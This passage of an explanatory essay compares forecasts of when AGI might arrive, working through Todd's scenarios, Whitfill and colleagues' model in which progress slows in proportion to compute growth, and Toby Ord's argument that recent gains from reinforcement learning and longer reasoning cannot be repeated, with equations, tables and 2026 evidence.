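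Taken literally, and with the fast scenario ending in 2030, these figures average about 9% a year until then and 6% a year from 2031 to 2035, which supports the claim that the earlier years carry more probability. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, half of the remaining probability lies in the next five years. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, therefore rises from about 11% before 2031 to about 13% from 2031 to 2035. If the fast scenario ends in 2029 instead, that chance falls from 15% to 11%. The article also claims that the yearly chance drops substantially if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, but its figures allow a large drop only after 2035.

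Other forecasters give both higher and lower figures. In a podcast debate summarized in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, who wrote what Todd considers probably the most influential case against near-term AGI, put it at about 20%. His median for full automation is 2040. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Todd cites in support of the fast scenario, also disagree with each other. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the median date for AI that can replace a company's coders at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's date fits the medium scenario better, because AGI would come after that.

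### What changed after March 2025

In the first version, Todd gave roughly even odds to two scenarios, transformative AI by about 2030 or a slowdown. He put frontier AI revenue at over $10 billion, a tenth of the current figure, and assumed that TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips because phones still used most of its advanced capacity. The limit on chips is therefore closer now, and AI has progressed faster than he expected. He has since removed a study reporting that an AI tool made materials scientists 80% more productive, after MIT said it had no confidence in the research.

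His clearest miss was on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* By September 2026 AI had solved nearly all of the problems, including a harder set that Epoch AI added later.

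Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that his other forecasts for the end of 2026 had also underestimated progress, that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it even more, and that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. But not every group underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median for a test of real software problems was 88%, above the actual score of 80.9%.

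These misses suggest that the four drivers were stronger than Todd thought, at least on problems with checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, or about progress once the inputs grow more slowly.

### Work that is hard to check

In his case against his own forecast, Todd concedes that AI will surpass people at well-defined tasks, including much of maths and coding. But most professional jobs also involve long projects with unclear goals and a lot of context, and developers can't easily train models on work that nobody can quickly check. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, total output rises only 1.8-fold. In this scenario, AI would remain a tool. Once it had automated the checkable tasks, revenue would level off, open models would catch up, and companies would find it harder to fund further growth.

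Some evidence supports this concern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on a class of easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, rather than the factor of about four expected beforehand. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes tests closer to running a business. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The bank balance of a real café in Stockholm managed by an AI fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many cafés run by people also fail.

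In reply, 80,000 Hours argues that AI is also improving at messy work, though from a lower starting point. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier and cleaner tasks in its suite. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Models can grade each other's answers, since judging a strategy is easier than devising one. Small gains in reliability can also suddenly make long tasks feasible. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99% per step increases its success rate to 82%.

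METR's messier tasks are still software tasks with automatic scoring, so they support the reply better for slightly messy work than for managing a business. Wiblin agrees that models are getting better at managing a business, but he knows of no test that shows whether the gap is closing. No company has published how much training on checkable problems improves other skills.

The rate of improvement matters more than the present gap. Suppose AI's time horizon for messy work is nine minutes, a twentieth of today's three hours. If it doubles every four months, AI can do month-long messy projects by early 2030. If it doubles every eight months, AI can do them by mid-2033, even without a slowdown in inputs.

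### How much the bottlenecks would delay AGI

AI companies need chips, electricity and money together, so whichever is scarcest can limit the growth of compute. If each had an independent 50% chance of becoming a bottleneck by 2030, there would be an 88% chance of at least one bottleneck. Companies might be able to overcome some of these limits by spending more. 80,000 Hours points out that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it, and that TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years.

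Slower compute growth alone would slow progress only moderately, so the larger slowdown Todd expects requires algorithmic progress to slow too. He expects it to slow because experiments need compute and harder discoveries need more researchers. The slowdown would probably be gradual because of the lag described in the previous section.

AI systems that do research could offset the shortage of human researchers. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Wiblin is less sure. He thinks a company that replaced all its staff with AI might progress only twice as fast, because compute would still be scarce, or it might progress ten or twenty times as fast.

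New drivers of progress other than automated research could also help, but Todd expects researchers to keep finding them only as long as compute and talent keep growing. New drivers would therefore become rarer as the old ones slowed. Existing drivers can still produce occasional jumps. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's Mythos model brought about six months of progress in three months, probably because it was much larger than its predecessors, and that progress returned to its earlier pace with the next release. He cautions that this pattern rests on two data points.

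If AGI lies just beyond the bottleneck, even a sharp slowdown delays it by only a few years. The table shows the time from the start of the slowdown to AGI, at the same growth rates as before.

| Orders of magnitude still needed | No slowdown | Compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
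| 4 | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | 12.7 years |

If both slow at the start of 2029 with one order of magnitude left, AGI arrives in early 2032, as in Todd's medium scenario. If four are left, it arrives in late 2041. So forecasters who agree on when and how sharply progress will slow can differ by nearly a decade about when AGI will arrive.

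## The view that progress slows in proportion to compute

Todd expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress too, and estimates the size of the effect by judgement. Whitfill and colleagues derive it from a model and conclude that AI's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. "Half as fast" here means half the logarithmic growth rate, so compute that used to grow 4x a year would grow 2x, and each order of magnitude would take twice as long.

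The paper responds to predictions, including one from Epoch AI, that compute growth will slow before 2030. Epoch AI argued that larger investments have longer lead times. A developer can rent chips almost immediately and buy them in about six months, but a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build.

### Two steady trends

The argument starts from two observations. The 50% time horizon grew 3.3x a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. Research compute (training and experiment compute combined) also grew at a roughly constant rate.

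The second trend is harder to establish, so Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed it for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. They took spending from the tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit and from Epoch AI's data, and excluded compute used to serve users. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

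### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The model keeps A (the efficiency of algorithms) and E (experiment compute) from Jones's equation, and adds Y (the 50% time horizon) and C (training compute). Its first equation is Y = F(AC), where F is some smooth function, so the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. Its second equation is Jones's ideas production function with experiment compute as the only input. The model omits researchers because compute, rather than labour, may be the main limit on research, and because leaving them out keeps the model simple.

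Let g stand for a continuous growth rate, and let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).

In the steady state of Jones's equation, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Substituting this gives

g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E).

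If a developer always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. The equation becomes

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

This is proportional to compute growth only if γ stays constant. The two trends supply the missing step. Since g_Y and g_R were both constant from 2019 to 2025, and λ and β are constants by assumption, γ must have been constant too. F is then a power law. If the power law continues to hold, the whole expression γ × (1 + λ/β) is a fixed number, c, and

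g_Y = c × g_R.

For OpenAI, c is close to 1, because the two lines have nearly the same slope. If compute growth fell from 3.3x to 1.8x a year, halving its logarithmic rate, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Because the equation ignores the lag before algorithmic progress settles at its new rate, it makes the slowdown begin somewhat too early.

### A test on two families of models

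Under a power law, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same whichever algorithms are used. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family at several sizes in nearly the same way.

They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted lines to the resulting 30 data points. The lines had to share one slope but could start at a different height for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different heights (R² = 0.906).

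The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had less data relative to its size and probably used its compute less efficiently. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error with the best balance of model size and data. This raised R² to 0.949.

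The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. In an appendix, the paper uses an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, c is 0.89, close to the ratio of about 1 in OpenAI's own trends.

Whitfill and colleagues consider the test consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends slightly at the top. The 30 points are also not all independent, since the same models appear under several benchmarks. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which have produced much of the progress since 2024. The test also concerns only F, the link between effective compute and the time horizon. The predicted slowdown also depends on better algorithms requiring more experiment compute, which the test does not show.

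### The forecast

To forecast the time horizon, the researchers multiply future compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assume that the compute bought per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecast extends the growth rate between 2029 and 2030 indefinitely.

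| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, and its delay is two years longer. Each doubling after the slowdown must therefore take about a year more than before, or roughly 19 months instead of seven. With c close to 1, that corresponds to compute growth of about 1.5x a year, the figure 80,000 Hours uses. AI also reaches any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of those doublings come after the slowdown. This calculation is approximate because the delays are rounded to whole years.

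The later dates depend heavily on the extension beyond 2030. For a milestone in 2033 or later, most of the wait assumes a growth rate taken from one company's plans for two consecutive years. The forecast also covers only OpenAI, though another developer could keep increasing its compute faster. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative and released a web app where users can enter their own compute path.

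### Changing the assumptions

The paper's first robustness check adds researchers to the ideas production function. The research input becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is their weight. With an outside estimate of 0.67 for α, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with compute, because the same investors pay for both, the reduction would return to 50%.

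The result depends on how fast compute and the workforce grow. The same values would give a reduction of 42% if compute had been growing 3.3x a year, and 39% with the more recent estimate that OpenAI's staff doubles every year. The check also fits poorly with the main model, which omits researchers on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. A weight of 0.67 means that 1% more researchers speeds up research twice as much as 1% more experiment compute. Omitting researchers changes the answer only slightly as long as the research workforce is human and grows fairly slowly.

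Another check allows γ to fall as compute grows, which would explain why the line bends at the top. This version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute at a γ of 0.45, and would take ten times as much if γ fell to 0.3. Declining returns therefore raise the effective compute needed to reach each milestone, and most of the increase has to come after compute growth slows.

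One problem with this variant is that growth in the time horizon has sped up, when it should have slowed if γ had been falling while compute grew steadily. γ could also rise, for instance if an AI that can do month-long tasks needs few new skills to do year-long ones, and the paper's main forecast would then overstate the delay. This possibility strongly affects other models' forecasts. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier.

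The proportional formula also requires training and experiment compute to grow at the same rate. The paper assumes, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, that 90% of research compute goes to experiments. If training compute then grew 4x a year and experiment compute grew 3x, the time horizon would grow about 10% faster than the formula predicts. A developer short of compute could also shift compute from experiments to training. Raising the training share from 10% to 20% would make the time horizon about 1.4 times as long, before subtracting the algorithmic progress lost by running fewer experiments. But a developer could double the training share only a few times before running out of experiment compute.

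### Cause and correlation

If two quantities each grow at a steady rate, the ratio of their growth rates is also steady, whatever causes the growth. OpenAI's staff also grew roughly exponentially, so someone who divided time-horizon growth by staff growth would find an equally stable ratio and could forecast that progress will slow in proportion to hiring. The causal claim comes from the equations, since the trends alone can't show whether this forecast or the one based on compute is right.

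The comparison within model families is better evidence of causation, because training compute varies while the algorithms stay nearly the same. It supports the claim that more training compute lengthens the time horizon. But training compute accounts for only about half of past growth. If it grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x a year, the paper's own estimate, then compute contributes 53% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms contribute 47%. How much a slowdown matters depends on what happens to the part that comes from algorithms:

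| Assumption about algorithmic progress | Fall in time-horizon growth when compute growth halves |
|---|---|
| Unaffected by compute | 26% |
| Depends on experiment compute and researchers | about 45% |
| Depends on experiment compute alone | 50% |

The evidence therefore supports a slowdown of at least a quarter more strongly than it supports the full half. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research, using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls those findings inconclusive.

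Algorithmic progress might also depend on compute because some improvements save a large share of compute only in large training runs, so developers can't benefit fully from them until they have enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect until training compute grows. If real algorithms behave partly like this, a compute slowdown would delay progress even if researchers kept finding good ideas. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without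 extra compute.

### Newer trends and larger budgets

Changes in growth rates can test the model better than steady trends can, and the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that it had grown about 6x in nine months, or 11x a year. If c were still close to 1, research compute would have had to grow 11x a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. If developers' research compute grew at a similar rate, c must have been about 2 over those nine months.

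Kwa warns that people overstate the precision of time-horizon measurements, and nine months is a short period. A change in c would not by itself refute the claim that halving compute growth halves progress. But the derivation requires c to be constant, and if a new training method can double it, later methods might raise it again. The gains might also have been temporary, in which case c would fall back.

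The faster trend also brings milestones forward. The following table repeats the forecast from more recent starting points, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026 and an 80% time horizon of three hours in September 2026. It assumes that compute growth slows at the start of 2028 and that each doubling then takes 2.7 times as long as before, as in the original forecast.

| One-month tasks | Doubling time before 2028 | No slowdown | Slowdown in 2028 | Delay |
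|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 131 days | autumn 2027 | autumn 2027 | none |
| 50% reliability | 7 months | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | 10 months |
| 80% reliability | 131 days | autumn 2028 | early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| 80% reliability | 7 months | early 2030 | summer 2033 | 3.6 years |

The delays are much shorter than the four and seven years in the original forecast, mainly because AI can now complete longer tasks than it could when that forecast was made. Longer tasks would still be delayed considerably. A year of work is 3.6 doublings longer than a month, and each doubling adds about seven months of delay at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. The slowdown therefore remains important if AGI requires AI that can complete projects lasting several years.

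OpenAI has also changed its spending plans. The forecast relied on an article about the company's "$350 billion computing cost problem". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reports that OpenAI gave investors a projection of almost $600 billion in February 2026, months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. By July, the projection through 2030 had risen to about $750 billion (Quartz, 2026). These figures may not all cover the same costs.

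A larger spending total has a fairly small effect on the forecast, because the model depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI spent 25% more every year, matching the increase from $600 billion to $750 billion, the time horizon would be 25% longer. That is a third of a doubling, or about six months of progress at the slower rate. If the totals are comparable, even the increase from $350 billion to $750 billion would bring milestones forward by less than two years. The timing of the extra spending could matter more. If it raised compute growth in 2029–2030 from 1.5x to 2x a year, and growth then stayed there as the forecast assumes, each later doubling would take 12 months instead of 19. OpenAI may also fail to build what it plans. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reports growing local opposition, including a statewide moratorium on data centres in New York.

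### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave research labour out of their main model, and this is its largest omission. In the model, AI systems that do the work of researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress, however capable they become. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms ever faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and limit their forecast to the period before any such process begins.

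The version of the model that includes researchers allows a rough estimate of how much help from AI would cancel the slowdown. If compute growth fell from 3.3x to 1.8x a year, then with the paper's values, effective research labour (human and AI combined) would have to grow about 5.4x a year instead of 1.6x to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate. Hiring alone could not sustain that, but AI systems might, provided that labour can replace scarce experiment compute as easily as it does in this version of the model.

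Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which more capable AI makes research more productive, which improves algorithms and makes the next AI systems more capable. They estimate that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The actual increase since early 2025 appears to be at most about 9% per point. This estimate takes the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spreads it over a 16-point rise in the index. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, though they expect the effect of each point to grow.

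Feedback below the 15% threshold speeds up progress but preserves much of the proportionality. In the long run, if each index point keeps the same effect, the feedback multiplies the progress that comes from outside inputs by a constant, which is about 2.4 at 9% per point. Halving the growth of all outside inputs, people as well as chips, would therefore still halve progress. But if the effect of each point rose from 9% to 12%, the multiplier would double and fully offset the halving. A fairly small increase in AI's usefulness for research could outweigh a large slowdown in inputs, well before progress became self-sustaining. The adjustment would take time, and bottlenecks in data or experiments could weaken the feedback.

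Whitfill does not treat proportional slowing as the only plausible outcome. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and Cunningham discussed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A footnote in the note cites the compute-slowdown paper as a reason progress might slow instead.

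In a February 2026 note, Kwa makes a rival forecast in which both labour and compute contribute to research. As AI automates more tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest. Each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI can do half of the tasks, and 100 times as many when it can do 99%. In the forecast, growth in compute and human staff slows after 2029, but the median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. This milestone covers only AI research and development, so it could come before AGI.

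Automated research explains only part of the difference between the two forecasts. Kwa assumes that algorithms were improving 5x a year in January 2026, compared with the 3.5x estimated by Whitfill and colleagues. He also assumes a much gentler slowdown, with compute still growing at nearly 2x a year in 2032. With values from the middle of his ranges, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031 if compute and algorithms kept growing at their January 2026 rates, so automated research roughly offsets the slowdown in his model. METR notes that the values are mostly educated guesses, and that Kwa can't easily check the model against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

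## The view that recent gains cannot be repeated

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, expects progress to slow even if total compute keeps growing at its present rate. In essays from 2025 and early 2026, he argues that developers got much of the recent improvement by moving compute into uses that had previously received almost none, and that each such move gives a large boost only once.

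### What a million times the compute buys

Ord's argument starts with the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. A language model's loss is its error in predicting text. In OpenAI's data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought. Halving the loss therefore takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

times as much compute. He considers this a very poor return, because computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if its cost rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. The law can hold perfectly and still be bad news, since what it reliably predicts is how little each increase in compute will buy. Better algorithms don't change the exponent. If they become three times as efficient, any given loss takes a third of the compute, but halving it again still takes a million times more. In an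 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had managed one such halving, and that after another one or two it would probably be "game over".

However, loss is a poor measure of usefulness. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With an exponent of −0.05, that lowers the loss by only 19%, yet people easily noticed the improvement both times. Ord accepts that the practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that a company could sensibly spend enormous sums on AI that replaces much of human labour. But he argues that progress has been fast because spending grew so fast, and that spending can't keep multiplying.

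### Where the gains of reasoning models came from

Ord compares three of the drivers that Todd lists. The first is larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The second is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The third is longer reasoning before each answer, which requires more inference, the computation done when a model is used. In Ord's account, pretraining drove progress until its growth stalled in 2024, and reinforcement learning and inference drove it after that.

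In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much of the gains came from better training and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the length of its answers and read off what it would score with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any gain over the older model at that length to better training, and the rest to longer answers.

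| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the longest answers were about 30 times as long and as expensive as the older model's. The developer pays that extra cost every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

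These shares understate reinforcement learning's contribution. Longer answers helped because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use them well, so the two gains depend on each other. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from the first generation of reasoning models. Ord would like to compare later generations in the same way, but outsiders lack the data.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the returns to further reinforcement learning from two charts that OpenAI released with its model o1. The charts plot o1's score on AIME, a difficult high-school maths competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord infers from the spacing that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement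 learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart that adds OpenAI's o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

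Ord combines this result with outside estimates that compare inference with pretraining. His educated guess is that any one of the following increases would match the step between two GPT generations:

| Use of compute | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100x |
| Inference | 1,000x |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000x |

Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning because they may write a very long answer and then learn only whether it was right, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every piece of text. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

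### A shift that happens once

Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If pretraining costs one unit, the total cost of training rises as follows:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
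| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Ord uses the step from 0.01 to 0.1 to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. Ten times the reinforcement learning would have added only 9% to total training compute. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

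The same limit applies when the total is growing. Suppose total training compute grows 4x a year, and the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 0.5% to 50% over two years. Reinforcement learning compute grows 40x a year during that period. After that, its share can't double, so its growth soon falls from 40x to 4x a year, or from 1.6 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Pretraining compute grows a little faster than before, because it no longer loses share.

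Suppose also that answers become 30 times as long during those two years and then stay the same length. Ord's exchange rates give these gains, measured in GPT generations:

| Source of gain | Two years of shifting shares | Next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Longer answers | 0.49 | 0 |
| Total | 1.48 | 0.80 |

Progress from compute falls by 46%, although growth in total training compute never slows. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, Ord similarly guesses that the boost from adding compute will be about half as strong as it has been since 2020. He means a single drop, not a halving with every new generation of models.

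Almost three-quarters of the drop in the example occurs because answers stop getting longer. If developers could lengthen them another tenfold in the second period, progress from compute would fall by only 23%. The example also leaves out better algorithms, which account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, according to Forethought's essay. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate and compute's contribution halves, overall progress slows by 30%. A threshold six years away at the old pace would then be 8.6 years away.

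Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same explanation for the acceleration since 2024 in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He considered another possibility, that time horizons grow faster as they get longer, but this wouldn't explain why progress on other benchmarks had also sped up. In December 2025 he expected growth to start falling back towards its long-run average about then, or whenever reinforcement learning came to use most of the training compute. Even so, he thought AI would probably automate coding by 2030, and a few months later he changed that date to mid-2028.

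### What agents cost per hour

METR tries to measure the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks whether rising spending accounts for part of the growth in time horizons. Because longer tasks should cost more, as they do when people perform them, he divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. If this hourly cost stays constant as tasks get longer, AI remains as competitive with people as before.

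He took his figures from a METR chart that relates spending on several agents to the length of the tasks they could complete. For each agent he found the task length with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, spending has to rise by a larger percentage than task length.

| Worker | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4, at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
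| Grok 4, near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5, on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, at its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3, at its full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. Agents fail half the time at their 50% horizon, so each success costs about twice as much as each attempt, even if the user can spot failures for free.

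Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the time-horizon trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend. But he had few models to compare and did not plot hourly cost against release date. For some OpenAI models, METR's prices were only estimates, so the true costs may be several times lower. The chart is much stronger evidence that agents become expensive near their limits than that hourly costs are rising over time.

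### Falling prices and better training

The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes how long the high costs last. Ord compared models that were all at the frontier when released, so his analysis leaves out how quickly a given capability gets cheaper afterwards. Costs fall as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips.

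In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall 5–10x a year for AI in general. At those rates, if an agent could build a complex piece of software for $50,000 today, the same work would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

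High costs would then delay the use of a new capability without preventing it. If AI can first do a job at ten times a person's price, it matches that price 12 to 17 months later. This delay stays constant if each new capability starts out equally expensive relative to human work, but grows if the starting price keeps rising, as Ord suspects. If the starting price tripled every year, each year of frontier progress would add six to eight months to the delay, and affordable capabilities would advance at 60–70% of the frontier's pace. Ord's objection therefore loses most of its force only if prices fall much faster than starting prices rise.

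Epoch AI also warns that the fall in prices might slow. Very small models may never become good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Its other objection concerns the 10,000x figure, which Ord derived from a few points on charts without numbered compute axes. Better methods can also raise the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. In one experiment, a newer reinforcement-learning method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as an older one, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. If frontier developers achieved the same improvement, reinforcement learning would match inference, needing 100x more compute rather than 10,000x for the same gain. OpenAI had little reason to save compute on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of total costs, so large savings may still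 have been available. Even with better methods, though, reinforcement learning could not keep growing faster than total compute. Each tenfold increase would be worth more, but developers would still achieve fewer of them each year.

### The results of 2026

In February 2026, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and appreciable slowing only from 2027. He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and about tenfold again after that. By his exchange rates, the two increases together are worth a third of a GPT generation. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising as developers spent more on inference.

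Even the small slowdown is hard to find. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 14 points a year, and AI solved nearly all of FrontierMath. This counts against Kokotajlo's expectation that growth would already be slowing, but it barely tests Ord's forecast for 2027.

Larger pretraining runs seem to have contributed to the year's progress, as in the jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. That fits poorly with Ord's claim that the growth of pretraining had stalled, unless the stall was temporary. Ord himself had predicted that developers would return to pretraining once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. But the gain from a larger model could also be a one-off, if Anthropic was catching up after putting its extra compute elsewhere. Progress returned to its earlier pace after Mythos, which is weak evidence for a one-off gain.

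Ord also shares Todd's concern about work that is hard to check, and thinks this problem makes benchmarks now overstate general progress. In a July interview summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century away, so he does not claim that the one-off gains rule out early AGI.

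### What to look for in 2027

The year 2027 will be a good time to test Ord's forecast because total compute will probably still be growing fast. If progress slowed after compute growth had slowed too, it would be hard to distinguish his explanation from Whitfill and colleagues' explanation.

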